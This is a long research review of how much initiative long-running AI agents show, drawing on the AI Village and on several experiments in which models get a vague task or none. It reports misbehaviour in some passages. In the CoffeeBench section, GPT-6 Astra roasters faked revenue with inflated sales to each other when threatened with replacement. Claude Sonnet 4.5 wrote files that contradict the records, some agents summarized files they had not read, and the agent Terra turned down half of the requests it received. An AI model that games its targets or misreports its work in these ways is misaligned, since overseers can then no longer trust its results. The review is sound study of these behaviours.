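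AI Digest reports that Claude Fable 5's merchandise store made its first sale within ninety minutes of the agent receiving its goal on July 6, 2026. While later orders came in slowly, Fable kept adding to the store and to a companion site with about eighty short fables, usually answering readers' requests within hours. It also drew hundreds of small pictures for other agents' poems and trained a tiny language model on the Village's chat logs.

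In August, Binksmith asked every agent to audit whether its work served its goal. Fable found that it had been working for "craft and goodwill, not conversion", meaning it hadn't tried hard enough to turn visitors into buyers. Its approach did bring in some money, since most of the orders came from people it had written to by name, according to AI Digest. But Fable had fifty products and twenty orders, which suggests that a shortage of products wasn't limiting sales.

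Claude Opus 4, an older agent, earned money faster than Fable. According to AI Digest, it made $126 in the 2025 merchandise contest, during which the Village ran for 31 hours, or about $4 an hour. Fable made $360 over four months, or about 50 cents an hour. The comparison is unfair to Fable because viewers could still join the chat for part of the 2025 contest. Even so, Fable's results show that an agent can take the initiative for months without making much more progress toward its goal.

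Claude Opus 5 is the strongest case of sustained initiative that produced results. Its first goal was to attract daily players to a word puzzle game. In late July a person named George moved it to mathematics, and by that evening it had disproved seven conjectures. The total reached about 197 by the end of August and about 480 by November 6, so its pace fell only from nearly 40 a week to around 30.

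Unlike Fable with its store, Opus 5 always had another mathematical conjecture to try, and it could test each one quickly without depending on anyone's attention. Many of the conjectures were claims about all graphs (networks of points and connecting lines), so one counterexample was enough to disprove them. Other agents could rerun its calculations, and they also found errors by reading its code. To avoid inflating its count, Opus 5 marked some results "counts ZERO" and retracted disproofs that turned out to be wrong or duplicates.

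It is less clear whether the disproofs matter to mathematicians. AI Digest's page lists a project on conjectures from TxGraffiti, a computer program that generates them, and disproving one of those may be of little interest. But some of the others came from published papers, including a peer-reviewed theorem from 2010. Opus 5 made real progress on its goal, though a high count of disproofs would not show that by itself.

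### Is busywork worse than idling?

An agent that idles and an agent that does busywork both fail to advance their goals, but busywork usually causes more problems for other people and agents. An idle agent mostly uses up its own running time, while agents producing at high volume also use shared resources. GitLab, where the agents stored code and published pages, gave them limited server time for building those pages, and the whole Village ran out of it in late August and again by early October. AI Digest doesn't identify which projects used it up, but agents were publishing thousands of chapters and patterns at the time.

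Busywork can also crowd out better offers. When DeepSeek-V3.2 proposed testing websites for accessibility, GLM-5.2 declined because it was "focused on maximizing deployment throughput".

This pattern is also harder to spot than idling. Terra's session titles made it obvious that it was on standby, whereas Opus 4.5 announced milestones. The automated nudges were meant to detect idling, not useless output, and even idling they detected unreliably. GLM-5.2 recorded more than 60 nudges that it considered mistaken, and Binksmith switched the system off "for now" in the second half of August.

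Busywork at least produces something that people may respond to. Opus 4.5 published so much that a reader named Kira fact-checked one article and found seven errors, which Opus corrected openly. A busy agent may also be easier to redirect. GPT-5.4 moved from scripted games to real ones after one comment from Binksmith, while Terra agreed with his criticism and kept waiting. But redirecting a busy agent doesn't always work. After staff asked Gemini 3.1 Pro to stop its repetitive Twitter messages, it switched to producing chapters.

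An agent can keep setting itself new subgoals and still pause often. GPT-5.5 put out more than 300 versions of its daily puzzle, yet 57% of its actions were pauses, according to staff figures. AI Digest reports that it conceded this was "higher than I should defend". Gemini 3.1 Pro produced new work about waiting. According to AI Digest, around the San Francisco event in June 2026 it created much of a gallery of 253 web pages, including one about a waiting room and another showing an hourglass.

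### Developer, model generation or situation?

The developer of an agent's model is a weak predictor of whether the agent keeps setting itself new subgoals. AI Digest names five agents that kept producing on a huge scale until the last hour of the July-to-November goal: Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash, GLM-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Their models come from four developers. OpenAI's models account for most of the long, deliberate waits, including those of Terra and Luna, and Tekofsky finds distinctive patterns within model families. But GPT-6 Sol, also an OpenAI model, was still adding to its nearly 3,000 findings from historical archives in the goal's last days.

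Model generation doesn't explain the split either. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had been in the Village since April 2025, was still writing hundreds of poems in November 2026, when the much newer Terra was on standby.

The situation has a clearer effect, because some agents behaved very differently when their work changed. From July 2026, GPT-5.1 had the goal of maximizing ethical behaviour in the Village. It spent the following months rewriting other agents' status reports, drafting safeguards and running formal safety votes, most of it on its own initiative. In the November census, AI Digest shows the same model opening one session after another titled "Idle until explicit GPT-5.1 task", now that a leader handed out the work. GLM-5.2 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also switched from mass production to careful reviewing once other agents could reject their submissions.

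Agents with the same goal still behave differently, so their situation can't fully explain their behavior. For one week in June 2026, the agents all had to beat the hardest game they could without code or solvers. AI Digest's *Beat the hardest game you can!* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 beat twelve games, while DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote "protocols" for playing and received six nudges for not playing anything. The difference could come from the models, the notes they had built up, or DeepSeek's more limited access to its computer.

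On this evidence, an agent's situation largely determines how it uses its initiative. A numerical goal encourages mass production, a person with a specific wish gives the agent something useful to do, and a leader who assigns every task leaves little room for initiative. By late November, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had earlier assigned itself 54,740 jobs, was opening sessions titled "Standby for Lead Claude Fable 5.2 directives".

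## Experiments with no task or a loosely worded one

The Village normally runs one copy of each model, so it can't show how often the same model would idle across repeated runs. Some researchers have tested this more directly by repeatedly starting agents from the same state, with a vague instruction or none, and recording what they do. Their results seem to conflict. In the largest experiment, most agents read files until they ran out of time. In a smaller one, every agent kept itself busy. In another, agents often continued a job after the researchers had blanked out its description.

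### A folder of unfinished work

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave agents a folder of files and recorded whether the agents did anything with it. Each of the four folders was based on a recurring job in public services: dividing up a city budget that residents help to decide, planning staff cover for hospital wards, putting together a college's course catalogue, and monitoring waterways. Each folder held records, procedures, a schedule and notes on the people involved. The records contained problems to find, such as a review awaiting a decision or a gap in the data, and the team that the agent supposedly worked for had the authority to deal with all of them. A useful and permitted step was therefore always available, which is hard to establish for agents in the Village.

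Each of ten models did 15 runs on every folder with each of four prompts, for a total of 2,400 runs of up to 50 turns. On each turn the agent could list, read, write or extend files, create a folder, run Python code, or finish. Nothing in the folder changed unless the agent changed it. Three of the prompts were open-ended and the fourth set an explicit task. A prompt added later sounds more like a busy colleague and asks the agent to see what needs doing.

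| Prompt | Runs that read the records | Runs that produced something |
|---|---|---|
| "Do what you want." / "Explore the environment and decide what to do." / "You have no assigned task." | 96.9% | 18.7% |
| "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing." (nine models) | 90% | 19% |
| "Create a short text file summarizing the files in the directory." | 50.0% | 86.0% |

A run "produced something" if the agent made a file or set itself a task at least once, so an empty file counted. Agents produced far more when given the explicit task, but many didn't read the records they were summarizing. Of the runs with that task, 86% produced something and only 50% read the records, so at least 36% produced something without reading them.

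Kozachek and Srivastava also sorted every run by what the agent had written by the end. The shares below combine the three open-ended prompts.

| Outcome | Definition | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | Wrote no file and ran until the turn or time limit | 80.3% |
| Stopped after reading | Wrote no file, read at least five of the records, then chose to finish | 2.7% |
| Boilerplate | Wrote only files that were under 80 characters, generic, or without any detail from the records | 6.3% |
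| Grounded | Wrote at least one file with content that could be checked, and none of it was wrong | 9.3% |
| Contradicting | Wrote at least one file with a claim that differed from the records | 1.4% |

The 80.3% and the 18.7% come from different measures, even though they nearly add up to 100%. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, was counted as producing something in 34% of its open-ended runs but wrote a file in only 10%, because setting itself a task also counted.

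Results varied much more by model than by folder. Gemma-3-12B, a small Google model, produced nothing in any open-ended run, while Apertus-8B, a small model with a fully open training process, produced something in 90%. But Apertus wrote only boilerplate in 52% of its runs. Claude Sonnet 4 was more useful, writing a grounded file in 37% of its runs, though it wrote one that contradicted the records in another 13%.

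Having real work in the folder made little difference to how often runs produced something. In an earlier experiment, Kozachek ran the same ten models 1,000 times in a nearly empty folder. With open-ended prompts, 16.0% of those runs produced something, compared with 18.7% when the folder held real work, and the gap could easily be chance. Rereading did increase with real work in the folder, from 13.9 turns per run to 17.7.

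### Noticing a problem and leaving it alone

With the "see what needs doing" prompt, nine of the ten models named at least one of the problems in 59% of their runs but worked on one in only 3.1%. The tenth, Claude Sonnet 4.5, behaved very differently. The table shows its results alongside those of six other models, with 60 runs each.

| Model | Said it needed an instruction | Named a problem | Worked on a problem | Idle |
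|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 98% | 87% | 10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38% | 53% | 20% | 73% |
| Apertus-8B | 7% | 23% | 7% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 82% | 87% | 0% | 100% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 57% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18% | 65% | 0% | 100% |
| Mistral-Small | 42% | 90% | 0% | 100% |

GLM-4.5-Air named a problem in every run but never worked on one, so its idleness evidently wasn't due to a failure to find something to do.

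Claude Sonnet 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4 when that model became unavailable, ran through Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code. The other models used a different harness, and this difference may have made Sonnet 4.5 more active. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Sonnet 4 also usually started work unasked in the budget folder without Claude Code. When told "Do what you want." there, Sonnet 4 wrote a grounded or contradicting file in 80% of its 15 runs, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87% of 15 runs.

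In 35% of its runs with the "see what needs doing" prompt, Sonnet 4.5 also wrote a file that contradicted the records, which none of the other nine models did. A wrong budget figure can do more harm than a missing report, because staff have to spot the error before they can correct it.

Kozachek and Srivastava's university used the test to choose an assistant for advising applicants. It picked Mistral-Small, one of the least productive models, because none of the model's files in the test contradicted the records or were boilerplate. This was a sensible choice because applicants bring their own questions, so the assistant rarely has to choose its own task.

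### Would the agents have asked?

Under the open-ended prompts, agents said they needed an instruction or a clarification in 32.4% of runs, compared with 1.2% in the nearly empty folder. This is possibly because it is less clear what an agent is supposed to change when the folder contains other people's records.

The agents could not ask anyone questions. They wrote these statements in a field for their thoughts, which the researchers searched for matching phrases. An agent therefore looks idle in the results even if it would have asked a colleague one question and then started work.

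But this can't account for most of the inactivity. In 51.7% of the open-ended runs, the agent wrote no file and didn't say that it needed an instruction or that the files should be left alone. These were about 62% of all the runs that produced no file. Sonnet 4.5 said it needed an instruction in 97% of its runs, but it usually worked on a problem anyway.

The rate of such statements also depends heavily on wording. In the course catalogue folder, Qwen2.5-7B said it needed an instruction in 60% of runs when told "Do what you want." Kozachek and Srivastava reworded this in two ways that mean much the same, and the rate was 0% with one and 100% with the other. Each rewording had only ten runs, but a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The agents' actions varied less. Across 16 combinations of folder and rewording, Qwen never wrote boilerplate, while Llama wrote only boilerplate.

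### What the idle runs looked like

An "idle" agent in this experiment kept acting rather than sleeping or announcing that it was standing by. The harness had no command for waiting, so an agent that didn't write or finish had to do something else, which was usually reading. Exploring the folder took up 84.1% of all turns, and rereading files took up 27.3%. One agent on Mistral-Small opened the README file on its first turn and was reading it again on its fiftieth. With the same prompt and folder, Claude Sonnet 4 read each file once and finished on turn 9.

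The open-ended runs also may not show idling, since "Do what you want." doesn't set a goal to advance. An agent could take "You have no assigned task." as a hint to leave the files alone. The "see what needs doing" prompt is a fairer test because the agent is told to look for work. The nine models other than Sonnet 4.5 were idle in an average of 87% of those runs. Even in those runs, an agent that listed the problems in its thoughts had arguably followed the prompt. In a chat, the user would have seen the list, but in this test the agent had to write it to a file.

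The choice of models also limits the conclusion. Four of the ten were small, with 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers learned in training), and most of the rest were older or cheaper versions of larger models. Kozachek and Srivastava had a limited budget and chose the models to cover a range of sizes and developers. The agents that spent months on standby in the Village in 2026 ran on much newer models. Sonnet 4.5's result suggests that stronger models might idle far less in this test, but one model isn't enough to establish a trend.

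### Agents that always found something to do

In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models three times each with no task. He found plenty of activity and sorted all 18 runs into three patterns.

- In seven runs, the agent gave itself a project. An agent on OpenAI's o3 studied how ants find routes and designed an algorithm in which "negative pheromones" mark paths to avoid. It wrote a program to test the idea, had no means of running it, and found four bugs by working through the code in its head.
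- In four runs, the agent experimented on itself. One on Gemini 2.5 Pro predicted that it would start its next cycle by sending a message. It read its notes instead, and then redesigned the experiment.
- In seven runs, the agent philosophized about its own nature. Claude Opus 4.1 did this all three times.

OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 started projects in all six of their runs. In the Village, however, OpenAI's models account for most of the long waits, and o3 began waiting within minutes on a holiday.

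Szeider's instructions included "You have no external task and can do what you want", which is very close to one of Kozachek and Srivastava's prompts. But Szeider also described the agent as designed for continuous exploration, said that nothing outside would trigger it, and told it that "you must proactively choose what to explore". An agent that did nothing would have been disobeying these instructions, whereas "Do what you want" on its own permits action without requiring it.

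The harness also kept the agents going. Each run lasted ten cycles, and the agent couldn't end it early. At the end of a cycle, the agent reflected and planned, and its final response became a private note that it read at the start of the next cycle. It could also store memories in a database, so a project could continue across cycles. The software alerted the agent if its reflections became too similar, though this rarely happened within ten cycles.

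The agents could also send messages to a human operator, who replied. Claude Sonnet 4 sent an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7. One Gemini agent began by asking what it was for, and the operator confirmed that it should come up with its own goals. A reply like that may be enough to get an agent started if it thinks it needs an instruction.

Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both experiments. In Kozachek and Srivastava's test, it typically read each file, wrote one summary and stopped. In Szeider's, it kept exploring for ten cycles in every run. At least part of the difference is due to the set-up, because Szeider's harness restarted the model, while Kozachek and Srivastava's let it stop.

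The two experiments also used different standards for activity. Szeider's agents had no records to work on and could only think, save notes and exchange messages, so he counted a series of reflections on identity as a pattern of behaviour. Kozachek and Srivastava would probably have classed many such runs as idle if the agents had left no file behind. Szeider's result shows that agents can keep generating text and plans without a task, but it gives little evidence about whether they would do useful work.

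### The same task again

An agent that has to choose its own task may choose badly. Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built a harness that prompted an agent running on Qwen3-4B, a very small model, to set itself a task at the start of each run. The agent then worked on the task, saved a summary to a file and started again. It could list, read and write files, including the code of its own harness.

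The agent solved its own tasks well, but they were mostly standard programming exercises, such as a calculator, a password generator and a leap year checker. It wrote several programs to check for perfect and square numbers. Nachkov and colleagues attribute these choices to how common such exercises are in the model's training data.

Sometimes the agent repeated a task because it had forgotten to record doing it, or had saved the result without saying what the task was. Its choices were most varied when the researchers encouraged it to record the task, what it did and the outcome together. Terra's notes in the Village caused a different problem, because they preserved an old rule that kept it waiting.

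The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study explored its folder only when the prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck reading the same files. It adjusted its tasks when a user asked for something more novel, but it didn't save the advice and had lost it by a later run. The study describes these behaviours without counting them, so it can't show how common they were.

(Agents on larger models may have favourite tasks as well. changkun, in *AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, reports informally that Claude always chose to build Conway's Game of Life, a simple simulation of growing patterns, while OpenAI's Codex always built a to-do app. The post doesn't say how many fresh starts this covers, so it's best taken as an idea for a proper experiment.)

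### Carrying on without a task

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, studied agents partway through a task. They took 400 moments from recorded runs in three simulated environments: a household, a science lab and an online shop. At each moment they replaced the task description with "xxxx" but left the agent's past actions, current surroundings and available actions unchanged. The agent could then act or ask the user a question.

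Five models gave ten responses at each moment. The table shows how often three of them acted instead of asking what the task was.

| Model | Household | Science lab | Online shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.3% | 36.7% | 94.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 72.8% | 41.9% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 88.0% | 92.3% | 92.6% |

The agents were more likely to act when the next step was obvious. For example, an agent that has picked up a phone and walked to a closed safe will probably open the safe. GPT-5.6 Sol acted 99.7% of the time in household situations like this, but only 28.9% of the time when it still had to choose an object, a destination or a procedure.

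Some agents noticed that they had no task and acted anyway. In the online shop, DeepSeek acknowledged that it had no task in 920 of its 960 actions. According to another model that Liu and colleagues used as a judge, all 920 depended on details of the goal that DeepSeek didn't have. Qwen3.5-Plus clicked on "grey" while shopping for curtains, reasoned from its own click that the user presumably wanted grey, and bought the curtains.

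GPT-5.6 Sol often acted without knowing its goal, while Terra and Luna, which ran on other GPT-5.6 models, knew their goals and waited for months. Both behaviors may come from following whatever the context suggests. Sol's history suggested another step in a job, and Terra's notes and latest sessions suggested more waiting. This is only a guess, because Liu and colleagues didn't test histories full of waiting, though doing so would take only a small change to their experiment.

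The researchers did find evidence that training can make an agent rely less on its task. They trained seven models further on recordings of agents doing jobs, with the task description always included. During training, the models' attention (how heavily they weight each part of their input as they write) generally shifted from the task description to the current surroundings. The researchers also replaced the task with one that made the next recorded action wrong. In most settings, the models became more likely to take that action anyway as training went on.

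A likely reason is that the next step in a recording can often be predicted from the previous ones. A model can learn to predict that an agent will buy the curtains without checking whether they match the order. Restating the task doesn't always help. One model correctly wrote that it had to put two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Liu and colleagues partly corrected this by adding a penalty to the training. They measured how much better the model predicted a recorded response when given the right task than when given a similar but wrong one. The penalty applied if this difference fell below its starting value. With the penalty, Qwen3-8B's average success on unfamiliar kinds of task rose from 42.5% to 47.6%.

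The "xxxx" experiment shows that an agent's next step can look purposeful without depending on the goal. It tests single decisions, so it doesn't show how long an agent would carry on without a task. It also doesn't measure waiting, because the researchers counted any command other than a request for the task as acting, even the science lab's command to wait.

### Idle drift

The opposite failure is to understand the goal, make a sensible plan and then not carry it out. *CoffeeBench* (2026), a simulation in which AI agents run coffee businesses, introduced the term "idle drift" for this in its June abstract. The example was Claude Haiku 4.5, which repeatedly chose to do nothing although its assessments and plans were coherent. A conference abstract for *CoffeeBench* adds that this led to long periods of inactivity and low net income. Neither abstract gives the number of days Haiku waited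 or the share of its runs affected, so there is no rate to compare with the 80.3% from the public-service folders.

The simulation lasts 90 days and contains two farms, two roasters and two retailers. The model under test runs one of the roasters, which buys green coffee, roasts it and sells it on. Other AI agents run the remaining five businesses. All of them have to maximize their net income, but they choose the steps themselves.

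In a revised version of *CoffeeBench* (Sugiura, Hattori and colleagues, 2026), each simulated day runs from 9am to 7pm, and almost every command takes half an hour, so an agent can use up to 20 a day. The exception is a command to wait until the next day, which takes no simulated time. If an offer or message arrives that same day, the software wakes the agent.

This makes idling easier to measure than in the Village. An agent could wait through the whole simulation with little more than 90 commands, while running a business normally takes hundreds or thousands of actions. Sugiura and colleagues also included a roaster that only waited, and it lost $2,806 over the 90 days. Some waiting is reasonable, for instance while beans are on their way, so a high number of waits wouldn't prove that an agent was idling. But an agent with cash to spend and no stock on order has little reason to keep waiting.

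The main text of the revised version covers eight newer models and doesn't mention idle drift. All eight did better than the roaster that only waited, though Gemini 3.8 Flash lost $210. The best model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, made $15,925, and Claude Haiku 5.5, the successor to the model that drifted, made $5,040. A simple program following fixed trading rules made $3,163. These figures suggest that the newer models weren't inactive for most of the simulation, but an agent could waste some weeks and still make a profit.

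How much a model does can also depend on how much it reasons before responding, which developers often let users set. On the lowest setting, Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept nearly the same profit margin but sold less than half as much coffee. Someone who saw only those runs might conclude that the model lacked initiative, though it would have been much more active on a different setting.

### Starting state, wording and harness

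The experiments conflict less once their conditions are side by side.

| Experiment | Starting state | Instruction | Ways out | Common result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kozachek and Srivastava | Records with unfinished work | Do what you want, or similar | Could finish but not ask | Reading until the limit |
| Szeider | No files and no past actions | No task, but must choose what to explore | Could message a person but not end the run | Projects, self-experiments or philosophy |
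| Nachkov and colleagues | Its own code and notes | Set yourself a task | Had to name a task | Small, familiar programs |
| Liu and colleagues | The middle of a job | "xxxx" | Could ask | Taking the next step, especially an obvious one |
| *CoffeeBench*, June version | A running business | Maximize net income | Could wait until the next day | Trading, except for Haiku 4.5's idle drift |

An agent seems to continue a job more readily than it starts one. Liu and colleagues' agents had already taken a series of actions they could build on, while Kozachek and Srivastava's agents had records containing several problems to work on but hadn't started on any of them. The second case is closer to the situations in which GPT-5.6 Sol still had a choice to make and acted only 28.9% of the time. An agent with an open-ended goal is in that position whenever it finishes something. An agent that has just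 read ten files may also be inclined to read an eleventh or reread the first.

The wording of the prompt determines whether doing nothing is an acceptable response. Szeider told his agents to be proactive, while "Do what you want." left agents free to do nothing. Most models didn't change their behaviour when they were pointed to the files and asked what needed doing, but they did when they were asked for a particular file.

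But a more exact instruction can lead an agent to satisfy the wording and miss the purpose, as when agents summarized records they hadn't read. Sugiura and colleagues saw a more serious case when they told both roasters to reach $20,000 in revenue within 30 days or be replaced. With GPT-6 Astra running both, the roasters sold each other coffee at hugely inflated prices in all three runs so that each could report the revenue. When the goal was just to maximize net income, none of the models tested had traded with the rival roaster. Adding a sentence that prohibited fraud or warned of an audit stopped the inflated trades.

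The harness affects what an inactive agent appears to be doing. An agent that has a wait command can use it, as Haiku did, but may reread files if it has no such command. If it can't end the run, it may think about its own nature for ten cycles. Comparing rates of idling across these experiments is therefore misleading, because the same tendency could show up as waiting in one and as reading or reflection in another.

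Researchers could separate these causes by varying whether the agent has an operator to ask, whether it starts with a job partly done, and whether it is told to be proactive, and testing all eight combinations. Kozachek and Srivastava's folders would suit this well, since their runs cost about five cents each. Running each combination 15 times with ten models in each of four folders would take 4,800 runs and cost about $240 at the same price, though newer models would cost more.

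Runs of 50 turns would still be too short to show how an agent gets stuck over weeks. But researchers could avoid the wait by giving some fresh copies of Terra's model the notes Terra had written by November, and others its notes from July. If only the copies with the November notes went on standby, the notes would be the cause. If both groups soon stopped publishing, the model or its harness would be a better explanation.

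## Whether low initiative is a habit carried over from chat assistants

Most AI agents run on models that developers also trained to be chat assistants. These models may have learned to answer a request and then wait for the next one, which could explain why agents idle when they have no request. Low initiative, meaning that an agent seldom starts useful steps nobody specifically asked for, would then come from chat training. The evidence for this is fairly good for agents that stop too early in the middle of a job, but much weaker for agents that stand by for months.

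### How the habit would form

A chat model ends its turn by producing a special marker, and it learns when to produce the marker the same way it learns which word comes next. Chat training consists mostly of requests and finished replies, so the marker nearly always follows a reply, and the model gets little practice at moving on to other useful work.

When an agent's harness calls the model again without a new request, the model may fall back on a familiar response, such as reporting that it has finished, asking what to do next or acknowledging the latest message. An agent that kept responding this way would look idle.

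Even a weak habit of waiting for instructions could stall a long job. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a job takes 30 steps and the agent has a 5% chance of handing control back to the user before each one. It would get through all 30 without stopping only about 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). If better training cut the chance to 1%, it would do so about 74% of the time.

Few researchers seem to have argued for this explanation directly. Kozachek and Srivastava mention behaviour left over from instruction tuning as a known failure when a model's objective doesn't determine what it should do, but don't test whether it caused the inactivity in their experiment. Nachkov and colleagues come closer, writing that their model had probably "never been trained to generate" tasks and tracing its odd choices of task to this. The model followed long, detailed instructions reliably but failed at deliberately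 vague ones, sometimes because it gave up too early.

Lack of practice at choosing tasks isn't quite the same as a learned habit of waiting for a user, though, because it may lead a model to choose badly rather than to choose nothing. The agent in Nachkov and colleagues' study chose badly, but it kept choosing because its harness required it to. The researchers see no reason why training couldn't teach models to choose better.

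There is also indirect evidence that instruction tuning teaches models the form of an answer. Liu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kung and Peng, in which models did about as well when their training examples described the expected kind of output but not the meaning of the task. If a model can learn the form of an answer without relying on the task's meaning, it could plausibly also learn to end its turn after answering. This evidence falls far short of showing that an agent with months to work would behave the same way.

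### OpenAI's advice on persistence

The best evidence that chat-trained models hand back too early comes from a developer's own advice to its customers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, developers should put up to three reminders in the prompt of any agent that runs on that model:

- Keep going until the user's request is completely resolved before "yielding back to the user".
- Use tools to look things up instead of guessing.
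- Plan before each tool call and reflect on the result (optional).

OpenAI says that these reminders turn the model from a "chatbot-like state" into a much more "eager" agent. Together they raised its score in OpenAI's internal tests on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems for an agent to fix, by "close to 20%". GPT-4.1 solved 55% of the problems, apparently with the reminders in place. It isn't clear whether the gain was a fifth, which would mean it solved about 46% without them, or 20 percentage points, which would mean about 35%.

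OpenAI gives no figure for the persistence reminder alone. Prompting the model to plan raised its pass rate by 4%, so planning probably explains only a small part of the gain. The rest could come from persistence, better use of tools, or both.

The benchmark's sample prompt more specifically tells the model that if it says it will make a tool call, it must "ACTUALLY make the tool call" instead of ending its turn. Several Village agents similarly announced work and then didn't do it. OpenAI also prints the model's response to a bug report that contains little more than the word "Typerror". The model first calls the report too vague and lists what it needs to know, as a chat assistant might, but then starts looking through the files.

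OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide* treats initiative as an adjustable trait called "agentic eagerness", the balance between acting unprompted and waiting for explicit guidance. Developers who want more of it can tell GPT-5 never to hand the task back because it is uncertain, or raise its reasoning setting, which affects how readily it calls tools. Developers who want less can lower the setting or limit the model to two tool calls. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 Troubleshooting Guide*, GPT-5 "can be overly deferential" when it works as an agent, and instructions to persist can reduce this. Neither guide reports a measured gain from those instructions.

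Cursor, which makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that it sometimes asked for clarification or next steps before acting. OpenAI reports that Cursor reduced this by telling the model more about the product, for example that users would see its edits as proposals they could reject. Cursor also had to soften an instruction to be thorough, which had made GPT-5 repeat unnecessary searches. GPT-5 was slow to commit to changes but gathered more information than it needed, much like the agents that kept rereading files in Kozachek and Srivastava's experiment. A habit of handing work back to the user would explain the delay in acting but not the extra searches.

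According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Prompting Guide* (2025), GPT-5.1 may end long tasks without a complete solution, and developers can correct this by telling it to be "extremely biased for action". OpenAI had also seen GPT-5 stop early at its lowest reasoning setting. Changing this setting doesn't change a model's training, so chat training can't be the only influence on when a model returns control to the user.

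OpenAI's more recent advice doesn't show a steady move towards more initiative. In the *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, the company tells developers to drop many of the step-by-step instructions that earlier models needed to stay on track, and to state the desired outcome and when to stop. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 is better at inferring what the user wants and how much work to do, but still advises developers to specify which steps need approval and which ambiguities should prompt a question.

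Early stopping is a concern again with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* says Astra is more likely than earlier models to ask a question when the answer could materially change the result. This "can cause it to stop" when the user expected it to make a reasonable assumption and carry on. OpenAI suggests having Astra do all the work it is already authorized to do before it asks for approval, so the user has something concrete to review. OpenAI also says it designed Astra to collaborate this way, which suggests that asking is not only a leftover from chat training. If it were, it should fade as developers train models on more agent work.

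All this advice is about finishing a user's request. The GPT-5.1 prompt, for example, tells the model to work without further prompting "once the user gives a direction". Terra had a direction, and its kickoff message even told it to be relentless, but nobody can completely resolve a goal like "maximize views". An agent that took the GPT-4.1 reminder literally would keep going forever, but the reminder wouldn't help it decide what to do next. It could as easily lead to tens of thousands of unrequested "jobs", like those of Gemini 3.8 Flash, as to a good video.

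### Do idle agents ask for instructions?

If an agent is waiting for a request, we would expect it to ask for one, or at least end its turn. In the public-service folders, agents said they needed an instruction in about a third of the open-ended runs. In 51.7% of the open-ended runs, they wrote no file and didn't say they needed an instruction.

The hypothesis fits some models well. Kozachek and Srivastava report that GPT-4.1-mini replied that it needed an instruction in 62% of its open-ended runs, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and Gemma-3-12B in 57%. These models were also the most likely to name the problems in the files and the least likely to work on them. They could apparently identify the work but waited for an instruction to do it. Kozachek and Srivastava point out that this returns the decision to the worker, who then has to write the task they had meant to delegate.

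But saying that it needs an instruction may not be what stops an agent from working. When prompted to "see what needs doing", Gemma said it needed an instruction in only 3% of runs, yet it produced nothing in any run.

The agents also had a "finish" command, the closest thing in the experiment to handing back the turn. With the same prompt, Apertus-8B used it in 90% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 57%, and these two models were also the most likely to write a file. None of the other eight models used it in more than 7% of runs, and most of their runs continued until the limit without producing a file. If the idle agents had simply learned to end their turn, they should have finished early.

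Chat training could still explain this if it teaches models to stop only once they have fulfilled a request. GPT-4.1-mini finished explicit tasks within a few turns, but with an open-ended prompt it continued to go through the files for all 50 turns. Without a request, it may have had no way to tell when it was done. This explanation is reasonable, but it would account for an agent being unable to stop, not for an agent waiting for a user.

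Terra also fits the hypothesis poorly. An agent waiting for requests should welcome them, but Terra turned down half of the 22 it received. According to AI Digest, it also made 43 requests of other agents. Some of these were probably its demands that others leave it out of their reports, which did nothing for its goal, but Terra made them without being asked.

Terra and Luna replied to nudges much as a chat assistant replies to a user. When Binksmith asked Terra about its standby, it gave a thoughtful answer and then went back to waiting. In a chat window, a user would have expected nothing more. This is probably the best evidence from either agent for the chat-habit explanation, though an agent that sincerely believed in its waiting rule would have answered the same way.

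### Does a clear task restore action?

Agents in the folders produced something in 86.0% of runs with an explicit task and in 18.7% of runs with open-ended prompts. In the Village, too, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Luna did useful work when someone gave them a batch of records to review.

This is weak evidence for the chat-habit explanation because nearly every other explanation predicts the same result. A clear task would also help an agent that has run out of ideas, or one that isn't sure whether it's allowed to change other people's records.

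A vaguer request makes a better test, because a model that was only waiting to be asked should have started work when told to "have a look at the files and see what needs doing". But among the nine models that Kozachek and Srivastava could compare directly, the share of runs that produced something rose only from 17% to 19% with this request. Most of these agents evidently needed a description of what to produce, not just a request to do something. This fits better with the idea that models lack practice at choosing tasks than with the idea that they wait for permission to start.

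### Do agent-trained models idle less?

If chat training causes idling, training on long jobs should reduce it. The early history of the Village fits this prediction. GPT-4o kept falling asleep, and its replacement, GPT-4.1, did not. OpenAI says it trained GPT-4.1 on a wide range of examples of agents solving problems. But Terra and Luna ran on much newer models and stood by for months, so agent training doesn't reliably prevent idling.

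Training on recorded jobs may make a model very persistent during a job without making it better at finding the next one. Liu and colleagues found that this training made models rely less on the task description. The same change occurred in one model they trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts instead of imitating recordings.

Newer models may also ask more often. When Liu and colleagues blanked out the task, GPT-5.6 Sol asked what the task was in 18.7% of responses in the simulated household and 63.3% in the science lab. Qwen3-8B, an older and much smaller model, asked in 1.1% and 3.5%. The two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to any particular part of their training. Asking was the right response in this test, so developers have a good reason to encourage it, even if the same tendency sometimes delays an agent that could have continued.

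### Do models with similar training behave alike?

Kozachek and Srivastava tested only instruction-tuned models, but when given open-ended prompts, some almost always produced something and others never did.

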